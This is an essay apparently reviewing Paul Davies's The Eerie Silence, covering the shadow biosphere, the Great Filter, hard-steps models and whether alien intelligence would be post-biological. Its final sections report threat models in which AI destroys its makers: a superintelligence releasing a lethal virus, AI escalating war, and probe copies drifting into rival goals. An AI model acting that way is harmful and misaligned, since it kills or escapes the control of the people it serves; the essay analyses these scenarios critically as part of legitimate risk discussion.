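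A second origin of life on Earth would be much better evidence that life is common than the first. Anyone who asks how rare life is must live on a planet where it began at least once, however unlikely that was, but it need not have begun there twice. Davies told Cooper that the search for a shadow biosphere was "the most crucial factor" in all of SETI.

Failing to find a shadow biosphere would tell us much less than finding one. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite an estimate that life could have started at least ten times on Earth with only one lineage surviving. The first successful microbes might also have eaten or outcompeted any newcomers. So we should probably expect to find no shadow biosphere whether life is a fluke or an imperative.

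Researchers had proposed ways to look for "weird life", but Guessoum (2010) noted in *Book Review* that they had found none. A few days later, in December 2010, *Science* published a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and eleven co-authors, including Davies. They reported that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could grow using arsenic in place of phosphorus, even in its DNA. The bacterium belonged to a known family, so it would not have come from a second origin of life even if they were right. But the finding would have shown that biologists could overlook radically different chemistry.

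Two other groups reported in 2012 that the bacterium still needed phosphorus and did not build arsenic into its DNA. *Science* retracted the paper in July 2025 because its experiments did not support its main conclusions. The journal did not allege misconduct, and the authors objected to the retraction. Nobody has found a shadow biosphere.

### The Great Filter

Robin Hanson, whose model of interstellar migration Davies borrows, approaches the question from the other end. In *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998), he lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that visibly fills the universe:

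1. A suitable star system
2. A molecule that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple cells
4. Complex cells
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. Explosive colonization

As far as anyone can tell, nothing we can see has completed the ninth step. Hanson concludes that at least one step must be far harder than it looks, and he calls the combined obstacle the Great Filter. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in a paper also titled *The Great Filter*, show how moderate obstacles could together form a large one. Eleven steps with a 1% chance each give a combined chance of $10^{-22}$, and the observable universe has about $10^{22}$ stars.

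How little we have searched so far is a good explanation for the lack of radio messages, but it is a weaker answer to Hanson. His argument rests on the lack of colonization, which he thinks we would notice without a special search.

If the hard step is behind us, humanity has already been lucky and may have a long future. If it is ahead, something stops nearly every civilization at our stage, perhaps nuclear war, an engineered disease or AI. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) hopes that Mars is lifeless, because if life began independently on two planets around one star, its origin can't be the hard step, and the hard step is more likely to be ahead of us.

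To see how much difference this could make, suppose someone is 60% confident that the filter is the origin of life, 20% that it is a later step in our past, and 20% that it is still to come. If life's origin is the filter, finding an independent origin on Mars is practically impossible. Otherwise, say the chance is 10%. For Martian life related to ours, say the chance is 10% if life's origin is the filter and 8% if it isn't, since a Mars with its own life might leave less room for ours. Bayes' rule then gives:

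| Where the filter is | Before | After finding independent life | After finding related life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 60% | about 0% | 65% |
| Later step in our past | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| Still ahead | 20% | 50% | 17% |

Finding life on Mars that began independently would raise the chance of a filter ahead from 20% to 50%, while finding life related to Earth's would hardly change it. Davies points out that impacts have knocked rocks between Earth and Mars throughout the history of the solar system, and that some could have carried living microbes. Martian life would therefore be weak evidence about $f_l$ unless its chemistry showed that it had a separate origin.

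The same reasoning applies to microbes on Earth. By Bostrom's argument, the shadow biosphere that Davies would love to find would be bad news.

Sandberg and colleagues agree that the position of the filter matters, but they think the silence is mostly evidence that it lies in our past. When they assumed that nobody had ever settled our part of the galaxy, their median estimate of $f_l$, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, fell by a factor of about $10^{37}$, because $f_l$ was so uncertain to begin with. Their estimate of how long civilizations last barely changed. The silence alone is therefore only weak evidence that humanity will die out soon. They say this could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about our past to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life on Mars that began independently would narrow it considerably.

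### Does life's early start rule out a hard beginning?

Davies discusses the filter on pages 86 to 89 of the book. According to Hanson's post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Davies sees a conflict between the filter and life's early appearance on Earth, and resolves it by supposing that life came from Mars.

The conflict arises from a statistical model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Hanson explains it with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The burglar almost always fails, but in the rare cases where he opens all five, the last three take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. The hardest lock takes no longer than the one that is ten times easier, because he runs out of time whenever it takes much longer.

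If evolution had to get through several such hard steps before the Earth became uninhabitable, we should expect them to be spread fairly evenly through the planet's history, but life seems to have begun too early to fit that pattern.

Hanson objected that Davies had relied on traces of life nearly 3.5 billion years old in Western Australia and had missed news of how little anyone knew about early life. That date has held up, and *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) describes microfossils there, 3.465 billion years old, as the oldest direct and undisputed evidence of life. Less certain evidence goes back much further. A 2024 study estimated that the last common ancestor of everything now alive lived about 4.2 billion years ago, only 200 million years after the first oceans.

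Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, uses this date to compare the hypothesis that life starts quickly on planets like the Earth with the hypothesis that it starts slowly. The minimum odds in favor of a quick start are

$$\frac{T}{2t_L} = \frac{5.304}{2 \times 0.204} \approx 13$$

where $T$ is the lifespan of the biosphere and $t_L$ is the delay before the first evidence of life, both in billions of years. Kipping counts odds above 10 to 1 as strong evidence. Using fossils 3.7 billion years old instead would give only 3.8 to 1.

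There is a simple way to understand the 13. Suppose that life and intelligence are both very slow to arise, and look only at planets where both appeared in time. Life would have started as early as it did here on about one in 13 of them. With $n$ hard steps instead of two, the fraction is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{t_L}{T}\right)^n$$

which is about one in five for six steps. An early start is therefore not very surprising if Hanson is right that there were several hard steps, and Davies did not need Mars to explain it. Mars would not have helped much anyway. Kipping estimates that it could have had oceans about 4.5 billion years ago, only 100 million years before the Earth.

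Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, conclude that life's early start does not rule out life being rare. In their simple model, the early date is about a seventh as likely if life arises at an extremely slow rate as it is at the best-fitting rate, provided that observers arise somewhere. This is compatible with Kipping's result, since someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against life starting quickly would still be at 77 to 1 against after accepting his odds. Kipping adds that the 4.2-billion-year date may turn out to be wrong, and that planets like Earth may themselves be rare.

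### Life from other stars, and science without Europe

Hanson's second objection is that Davies overlooked growing support for the idea that rocks can carry life between stars. Davies writes that a rock from Earth has only an infinitesimal chance of reaching an Earth-like planet around another star, and that microbes would be unlikely to survive the trip. He therefore thinks life on a distant planet would clearly have originated separately. Hanson and three colleagues returned to the idea that life can spread between stars in a 2021 paper, which Moore (2022) reviews in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. If life on Earth came from elsewhere, some of the hard steps could have happened before the Earth existed.

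Kipping's estimate favors Davies. An interstellar object hits the Earth about once every 200 million years, so nearly all such objects would have to carry life for one to have brought it here in time. The estimate is based on today's density of objects between the stars, so it doesn't settle whether young stars swapped rocks while they were still crowded together in the cluster where they formed.

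The third objection is that intelligent species may not inevitably discover science. Davies traces the scientific method to Greek philosophy and medieval European monotheism, and says he has never heard a convincing argument that science would ever have emerged if an asteroid had hit Paris in 1300 and destroyed European culture. Hanson replies that most economic historians would put the chance of high technology arising somewhere within the following 10,000 years at well above 10%.

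Hanson's argument is stronger. A 10,000-year delay in developing science is negligible here, and even a 10% chance of developing it would account for just one of the 22 factors of ten in Wilman and colleagues' example. Even if Davies is right that science was a lucky accident in Europe, it need not be rare among intelligent species.

### Were there any hard steps?

Mills and colleagues question whether evolution required any improbable steps. The popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The main reason people think these were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. But the first lineage to succeed may have taken over the available habitat and kept others out, or other lineages may have evolved the same thing and died out without a trace.

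Plants and algae, for example, get their photosynthetic machinery from a bacterium that one of their ancestors absorbed more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognized that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same thing with a different bacterium around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

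Mills and colleagues suggest that humans appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them, for instance by building up enough oxygen in the air. They don't claim to have disproved the hard steps. If they are right, though, Hanson's argument becomes more worrying, because less of the filter can be behind us.

Davies has since co-authored a paper that takes the other side, *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026). It proposes two especially hard steps, the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without machinery to read it, but in living cells the instructions for building that machinery are written in the code. The two had to develop together, and most attempts might have failed before they became stable. Language presents a similar problem, because speakers need shared words to cooperate but must cooperate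 to establish them.

Prokopenko and colleagues point out that a rare step need not happen late, so the early start of life does not count against the ones they propose. But they only conjecture why these steps would be hard and do not calculate how hard they were. Wilman and colleagues report that the evolution of complex cells is the step most often suggested as a filter in our past.

### Davies's verdict

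Near the end of the book, Davies gives three answers to the question of whether we are alone. As a scientist, he concludes that "we are probably the only intelligent beings in the observable universe" (quoted on Goodreads' *The Eerie Silence Quotes*), and adds that he would not be very surprised if life existed only in the solar system. It is hard to see how he gets to "probably" if, as he complains about the Drake equation, nobody can put a probability on life's origin. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 39% to 85% after taking the silence into account, depending on what one thinks the silence rules out. Davies's answer is reasonable if the absence of alien settlers is strong evidence, but too confident if all we have is a lack of radio signals from nearby stars.

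As a philosopher, Davies is uneasy about humanity being alone in the universe. "I wonder what all that stuff out there is for," he writes, in a passage Jeff Foust quotes in his review of *The Eerie Silence*. As a human being, he has never lost his schoolboy fascination with aliens, and he can think of no discovery more thrilling than clear evidence that they exist.

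## Would alien intelligence be machine intelligence, and would that explain the silence?

Davies thinks humans are probably alone. In a passage from *The Eerie Silence* on Goodreads, he also calls biological intelligence "only a transitory phenomenon" and says that any alien intelligence we encounter is overwhelmingly likely to be post-biological. By this he means intelligence that began with living creatures but now runs on designed systems. Carrigan notes in a review of the book that Davies holds both views. They are compatible because the second only describes what aliens would be like if they exist.

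### The case for machine aliens

Davies shares this argument with several other writers. It has four steps:

1. A technological civilization can last for millions of years.
2. It builds intelligent machines soon after it invents radio.
3. The machines outstrip their makers and begin to design their own successors.
4. Nearly all of a long-lived civilization's history therefore comes after the machines take over, so that is the stage at which we should expect to find it.

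The second step relies on human experience. Shostak (2017) wrote *Introduction*, an editorial for papers from a 2015 symposium that Davies and Martin Rees chaired. In it, he expects humans to build machines with general intelligence within a century or two of inventing radio transmitters and lasers. Progress in AI since 2010 has made this prediction easier to believe.

For the third step, Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, points out that machines could engineer better descendants instead of relying on Darwinian evolution. The philosopher Susan Schneider gives physical reasons in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020). Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. A skull limits the size of a brain, but a machine can keep growing. It can also be copied and backed up, and it can survive journeys between stars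 that would kill a living creature.

The historian of astronomy Steven Dick made most of this case before *The Eerie Silence* came out. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, credits earlier versions to MacGowan and Ordway in 1966, Davies himself in 1995 and Shostak in 1998. Dick estimates that intelligence could have evolved in our galaxy four to five billion years ago, if it usually takes about as long as it did on Earth. He proposes an "Intelligence Principle": any society that can increase its intelligence will do so, or risk losing out to a competitor that does. He expects hybrids of humans and machines between 100 and 1,000 years after a civilization enters the computer age, and machines after that. If the biological stage lasts about a thousand years and a civilization can last a billion, only one civilization in a million is biological at any given time.

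Dick's figure assumes that every civilization survives the change, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on that. If only one in 1,000 survived, and the survivors lasted a billion years, machine civilizations would still outnumber biological ones by about 1,000 to one. The argument fails only if practically none survive, or if machine civilizations die out almost as quickly as biological ones. In UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA*, Schneider limits her claim to the most advanced civilizations and makes it conditional on their surviving "their technological maturity".

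### Designed Intelligence

In *Designed Intelligence*, an essay published five years after the book, Davies (2015) objects to the word "artificial". He expects engineers to grow neural circuits from genetically modified cells, which would blur the line between machines and organisms. Humans would design the first such systems, which would soon take over the designing and set off a runaway increase in complexity.

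The essay describes three possible futures for humans. In the first, people decline to enhance themselves on ethical grounds and accept a subordinate place. In the second, they modify their own brains and bodies and later let designed intelligence manage the process, becoming superhuman in a way but still inferior to the machines. In the third, enhanced humans and designed intelligence merge.

Davies doesn't include a future in which humans stay in charge, or one in which the machines kill them. He thinks designed minds will be so unlike ours that almost all the traditional questions about the dangers of AI will be "transcended". It is hard to see why, since people living alongside a mind with what he calls an "incomprehensible agenda" would have more reason to ask whether it is dangerous.

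### Would such a mind have a self?

Davies admits that this prospect makes him "nostalgic-in-advance" for personal identity (p. 162 of the book, quoted by Hanson on Overcoming Bias). Computers can link up and pool their resources freely, so a network with no sense of self could redesign itself, merge with other systems and grow without fear, while a network that took such changes personally would hold itself back. The 2015 essay adds that human brains are only loosely connected, through communication, whereas designed systems would be connected directly and completely.

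Hanson agrees with much of this. He expects our descendants to let others inspect their internal workings, to swap important parts of their minds, and often to merge into new creatures with memories from several pasts. But he thinks they could still cherish a sense of identity, because someone can love who they are while expecting to change.

Hanson seems right. Davies gives a good reason why advanced minds would not fear change, but a mind without that fear can still have a self.

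Schneider asks whether such minds would have any experiences. Humans seem to need consciousness mainly for new tasks that require slow, deliberate attention. Very little would be new to a superintelligence, so it might run more efficiently without consciousness. Companies might also avoid building conscious machines for fear of being accused of slavery. But in the UConn interview, she calls intelligence without consciousness possible but unlikely. This question matters more than personal identity to how we should feel about a galaxy full of machines, because a universe of minds that experience nothing would be a bleak successor to ours.

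### How machines could produce silence

In his *Physics World* article, *The Eerie Silence*, Davies suggests that the most powerful minds in the universe might run on quantum computers. He borrows the physicist Frank Wilczek's word for them, "quintelligence". They might be small, use hardly any energy, and sit in intergalactic space to take advantage of the cold. We would never notice them. Guessoum finds a similar idea in the book, a quantum computer in the coldest reaches of the galaxy.

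Cold would help because heat disturbs the delicate states that a quantum computer relies on. It also makes ordinary computing cheaper. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, this minimum is about 110 times lower than at room temperature.

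Such minds might also have no interest in being found. According to Jeff Foust's review of *The Eerie Silence*, Davies thinks machine intelligence might retreat into its own cyberspace and ignore the physical universe. Dick suspects post-biological minds would rather receive signals from creatures like us than send them. Schneider compares visiting us to crossing the universe to interact with an ant, and questions whether anyone would do that.

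Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019) suggest that advanced machines might communicate through quantum entanglement, which we could not detect. This is a poor explanation for the silence, because entanglement can't carry a message unless the sender also transmits something through an ordinary channel, such as light or radio.

If machine minds are this quiet, however, Davies has less reason to expect the first intelligence we meet to be a machine. If machine civilizations outnumbered biological ones by 1,000 to one, but each was 10,000 times harder to detect, the odds would be ten to one that the first civilization we found was biological. Davies could still be right that most intelligence is post-biological, but astronomers should plan for whatever is easiest to detect.

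### Is this anthropocentrism again?

Davies's own argument is open to the charge he makes against SETI researchers, that they model aliens on the humans of their own time. The only species known to have built computers is ours, and it has had them for less than a century. Dick admits that without a good theory of how cultures evolve, "we are reduced at present to the extrapolation of current trends". People imagined Martians who wanted land in the 1890s and aliens who wanted information in the 1990s, so it's a little suspicious that Davies, writing in 2010, imagines aliens that live in cyberspace and use quantum computers.

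The argument is stronger where it relies on physics. Transistors are faster than neurons and vacuum harms living tissue everywhere in the universe, so thinking machines would have these advantages for any species that builds them. That most species would build them is a guess about behavior, although competition makes it a reasonable one.

The idea that the machines would withdraw is much weaker. Davies writes that we cannot know what such minds would prioritize, and Schneider calls it "the height of hubris" to claim to foresee the energy needs of a civilization millions of years ahead of ours. If they are right, we cannot predict that the machines would want little energy and take no interest in the rest of the universe. Davies was also less confident about the hardware by 2015, writing that it was "possible (just)" that designed brains would use quantum effects.

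### Nearly all of them would have to stay quiet

Even if withdrawal is common, it explains the absence of alien settlers only if it is almost universal. If there are $N$ machine civilizations and each independently has a probability $q$ of staying quiet, the chance that they all do is

$$q^N$$

Davies uses the Drake equation to arrive at 10,000 civilizations. If each is 99.9% likely to stay quiet, we should expect about ten to expand visibly, and the chance that none does is about one in 22,000. For an even chance of complete silence, each civilization's chance of expanding visibly could be no more than about one in 14,000. If there were only ten civilizations, that chance could be as high as 7%, but then the rarity of civilizations would explain most of the silence.

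The calculation treats civilizations as independent. If some fact of physics made expansion pointless for everyone, they might all stay home for the same reason. But nobody has identified such a fact, and machines seem to make expansion easier.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates the cost. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of

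$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times (3 \times 10^6)^2 = 4.5 \times 10^{13}\ \text{joules}$$

Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher, imagines a civilization that launches one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. Each probe would carry about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometer of space near the Earth in nine hours. All the probes together would carry about as much as humanity now uses in seven hours. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

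These figures leave out the energy wasted in launching a probe and the problem of stopping it at its destination. The true figures could be many times higher and still be trivial for a civilization that could build machines in space without help from home. A probe also needs no food, air or company on a journey of several centuries.

Ivliev argues that such a civilization would have good reasons to send probes, even if it did most of its thinking at home. A civilization in one place can lose everything in one disaster. Copies of its knowledge around other stars would be a cheap form of insurance, worth buying if

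$$pV > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of such a disaster over some period, $V$ is the value the civilization places on surviving it and $c$ is the cost of the probes. Since $c$ is tiny, almost any concern for the future is enough.

This leaves out the possibility that the probes are dangerous. Over thousands of years a distant copy might change its goals, and it could come back as a rival. If the probes have a probability $r$ of causing a disaster just as bad, the condition becomes

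$$(p - r)V > c$$

and it fails whenever $r$ is larger than $p$, however cheap the probes are. A cautious AI might therefore refuse to make copies that it could not control. Ivliev replies that a civilization could limit how often its probes reproduce, or send probes that don't reproduce at all. Some civilizations would presumably accept that risk, and one would be enough.

### Is AI the Great Filter?

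Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI could explain the silence by destroying civilizations. He thinks civilizations develop AI faster than they learn to live on other planets. While everyone is still on one planet, AI could escalate a conflict into nuclear war, or a superintelligence could decide that its makers were a nuisance and release a lethal virus. Garrett concludes that technical civilizations typically last only 100 to 200 years.

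He puts this into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1, and he takes an optimistic value of 0.1 for the fraction of suitable planets that go on to produce a technical civilization. That gives

$$N \approx 0.01\,L$$

or one or two civilizations in the galaxy at a time.

This matches the silence, but so would many other combinations of values. Garrett notes that biologists often suggest far lower values for the second factor. If it were one in a trillion, the galaxy would have about 0.001 civilizations at a time even if each lasted ten billion years, and we would not need AI to explain the silence. $L$ is also an average, so a few survivors can raise it greatly. If one civilization in 1,000 escaped and lasted 100 million years, the average would be about 100,000 years and there would be about 1,000 civilizations at a time. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) makes the general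 point that a Great Filter has to work with near certainty throughout the universe.

Another problem with the virus scenario is that a superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist afterwards. Garrett himself says that a post-biological civilization would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy, so replacing the makers with machines doesn't explain why we see no aliens. For AI to be the filter, something must stop the machines too, and there are at least four proposals for what that might be.

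Garrett's conclusion refers to the demise of both the biological and the post-biological civilization. A nuclear war could destroy both if it came while the machines still needed people to run power stations and make spare parts. The AI would have to be powerful enough to help destroy a civilization but not yet able to survive without one. This could happen to some civilizations, but Garrett gives no reason why nearly all of them would be destroyed in that interval.

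**The machines choose not to expand.** Ivliev describes a May 2026 article by the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who argues that civilizations will hand their most complicated decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would drop the idea of settling the galaxy if the main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev accepts that an AI might have no use for flags and heroic crews, but points out that what is rational depends on its goals. An AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or study other living worlds would have a sensible reason to send probes.

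**The machines expand quietly.** Ivliev expects small, slow probes that hibernate for long periods, signal rarely and leave most resources alone. Searches for waste heat and powerful transmitters would miss them. Yet he concludes that no old civilization within reach of us ever developed self-sustaining industry in space, because we should expect to find its relics if one had. This conclusion is premature, because he also says that a small, inactive artifact would be very hard to detect, and searches for artifacts in the solar system have barely begun. Quiet probes remain possible, but to explain the silence they would have to be quiet almost everywhere.

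**The machines stop when their makers die out.** Darren Dougan thinks prosperous species stop having enough children to replace themselves (*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, 2026). In his main projection, women eventually have an average of 1.35 children each, and the human population falls to about 10,000 around the year 3000. Machines take over the work but remain tools, so they stop running once nobody needs them. Dougan thanks Davies for comments on an earlier version, which does not mean that Davies agrees.

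Dougan also infers that machines will never become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe. This doesn't follow, because a probe doesn't need to be conscious to mine an asteroid and build another probe, and an unconscious machine could keep following its last instructions after its owners were gone. We may also see no colonizing machines simply because hardly anyone ever existed to build them. The depopulation projection assumes that fertility will stay low for centuries in every part of the population, but any group that kept having large families would gradually become a larger share of it.

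### What this means for the risk from AI on Earth

The silence is less informative about AI than Garrett's argument implies. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that nearly every civilization at our stage, including ours, will meet the same one of four fates, and that the table gives the probability of each before we look at the sky. Suppose also that such civilizations are equally likely to be common or so rare that we would see nobody in any case. If they are common, we see nobody only under the last two fates, which have a combined probability of 20%. Given the silence, civilizations are therefore five times as likely to be rare as common.

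| Fate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Makers survive and expand visibly | 60% | 50% |
| AI replaces its makers and expands visibly | 20% | 17% |
| Makers and AI both perish | 10% | 17% |
| The survivors stay quiet | 10% | 17% |

The silence raises the combined chance that AI replaces us or that everyone perishes only from 30% to 33%. It makes it more likely that a civilization and its machines perish together, but it is no evidence about whether an AI capable of expanding would serve its makers or get rid of them. We would see the expansion either way, so the first outcome stays three times as likely as the second.

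The size of this increase depends on how confident someone already was that civilizations are common. For someone who was 90% sure, the silence would raise the chance that both perish from 10% to 36%. But such confidence is hard to justify because the origin of life is so poorly understood. For the same reason, Sandberg and colleagues found that the silence hardly changed their estimate of how long civilizations last.

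A superintelligence could still kill everyone on Earth, whether or not the same thing has happened elsewhere. The behavior of actual AI systems is much better evidence about this risk than the absence of alien signals. That evidence alone can support Garrett's call for urgent regulation. He also recommends settling other planets so that some people would survive a disaster on Earth. That might help against a nuclear war, but it would be poor protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could cross space more easily than people could.
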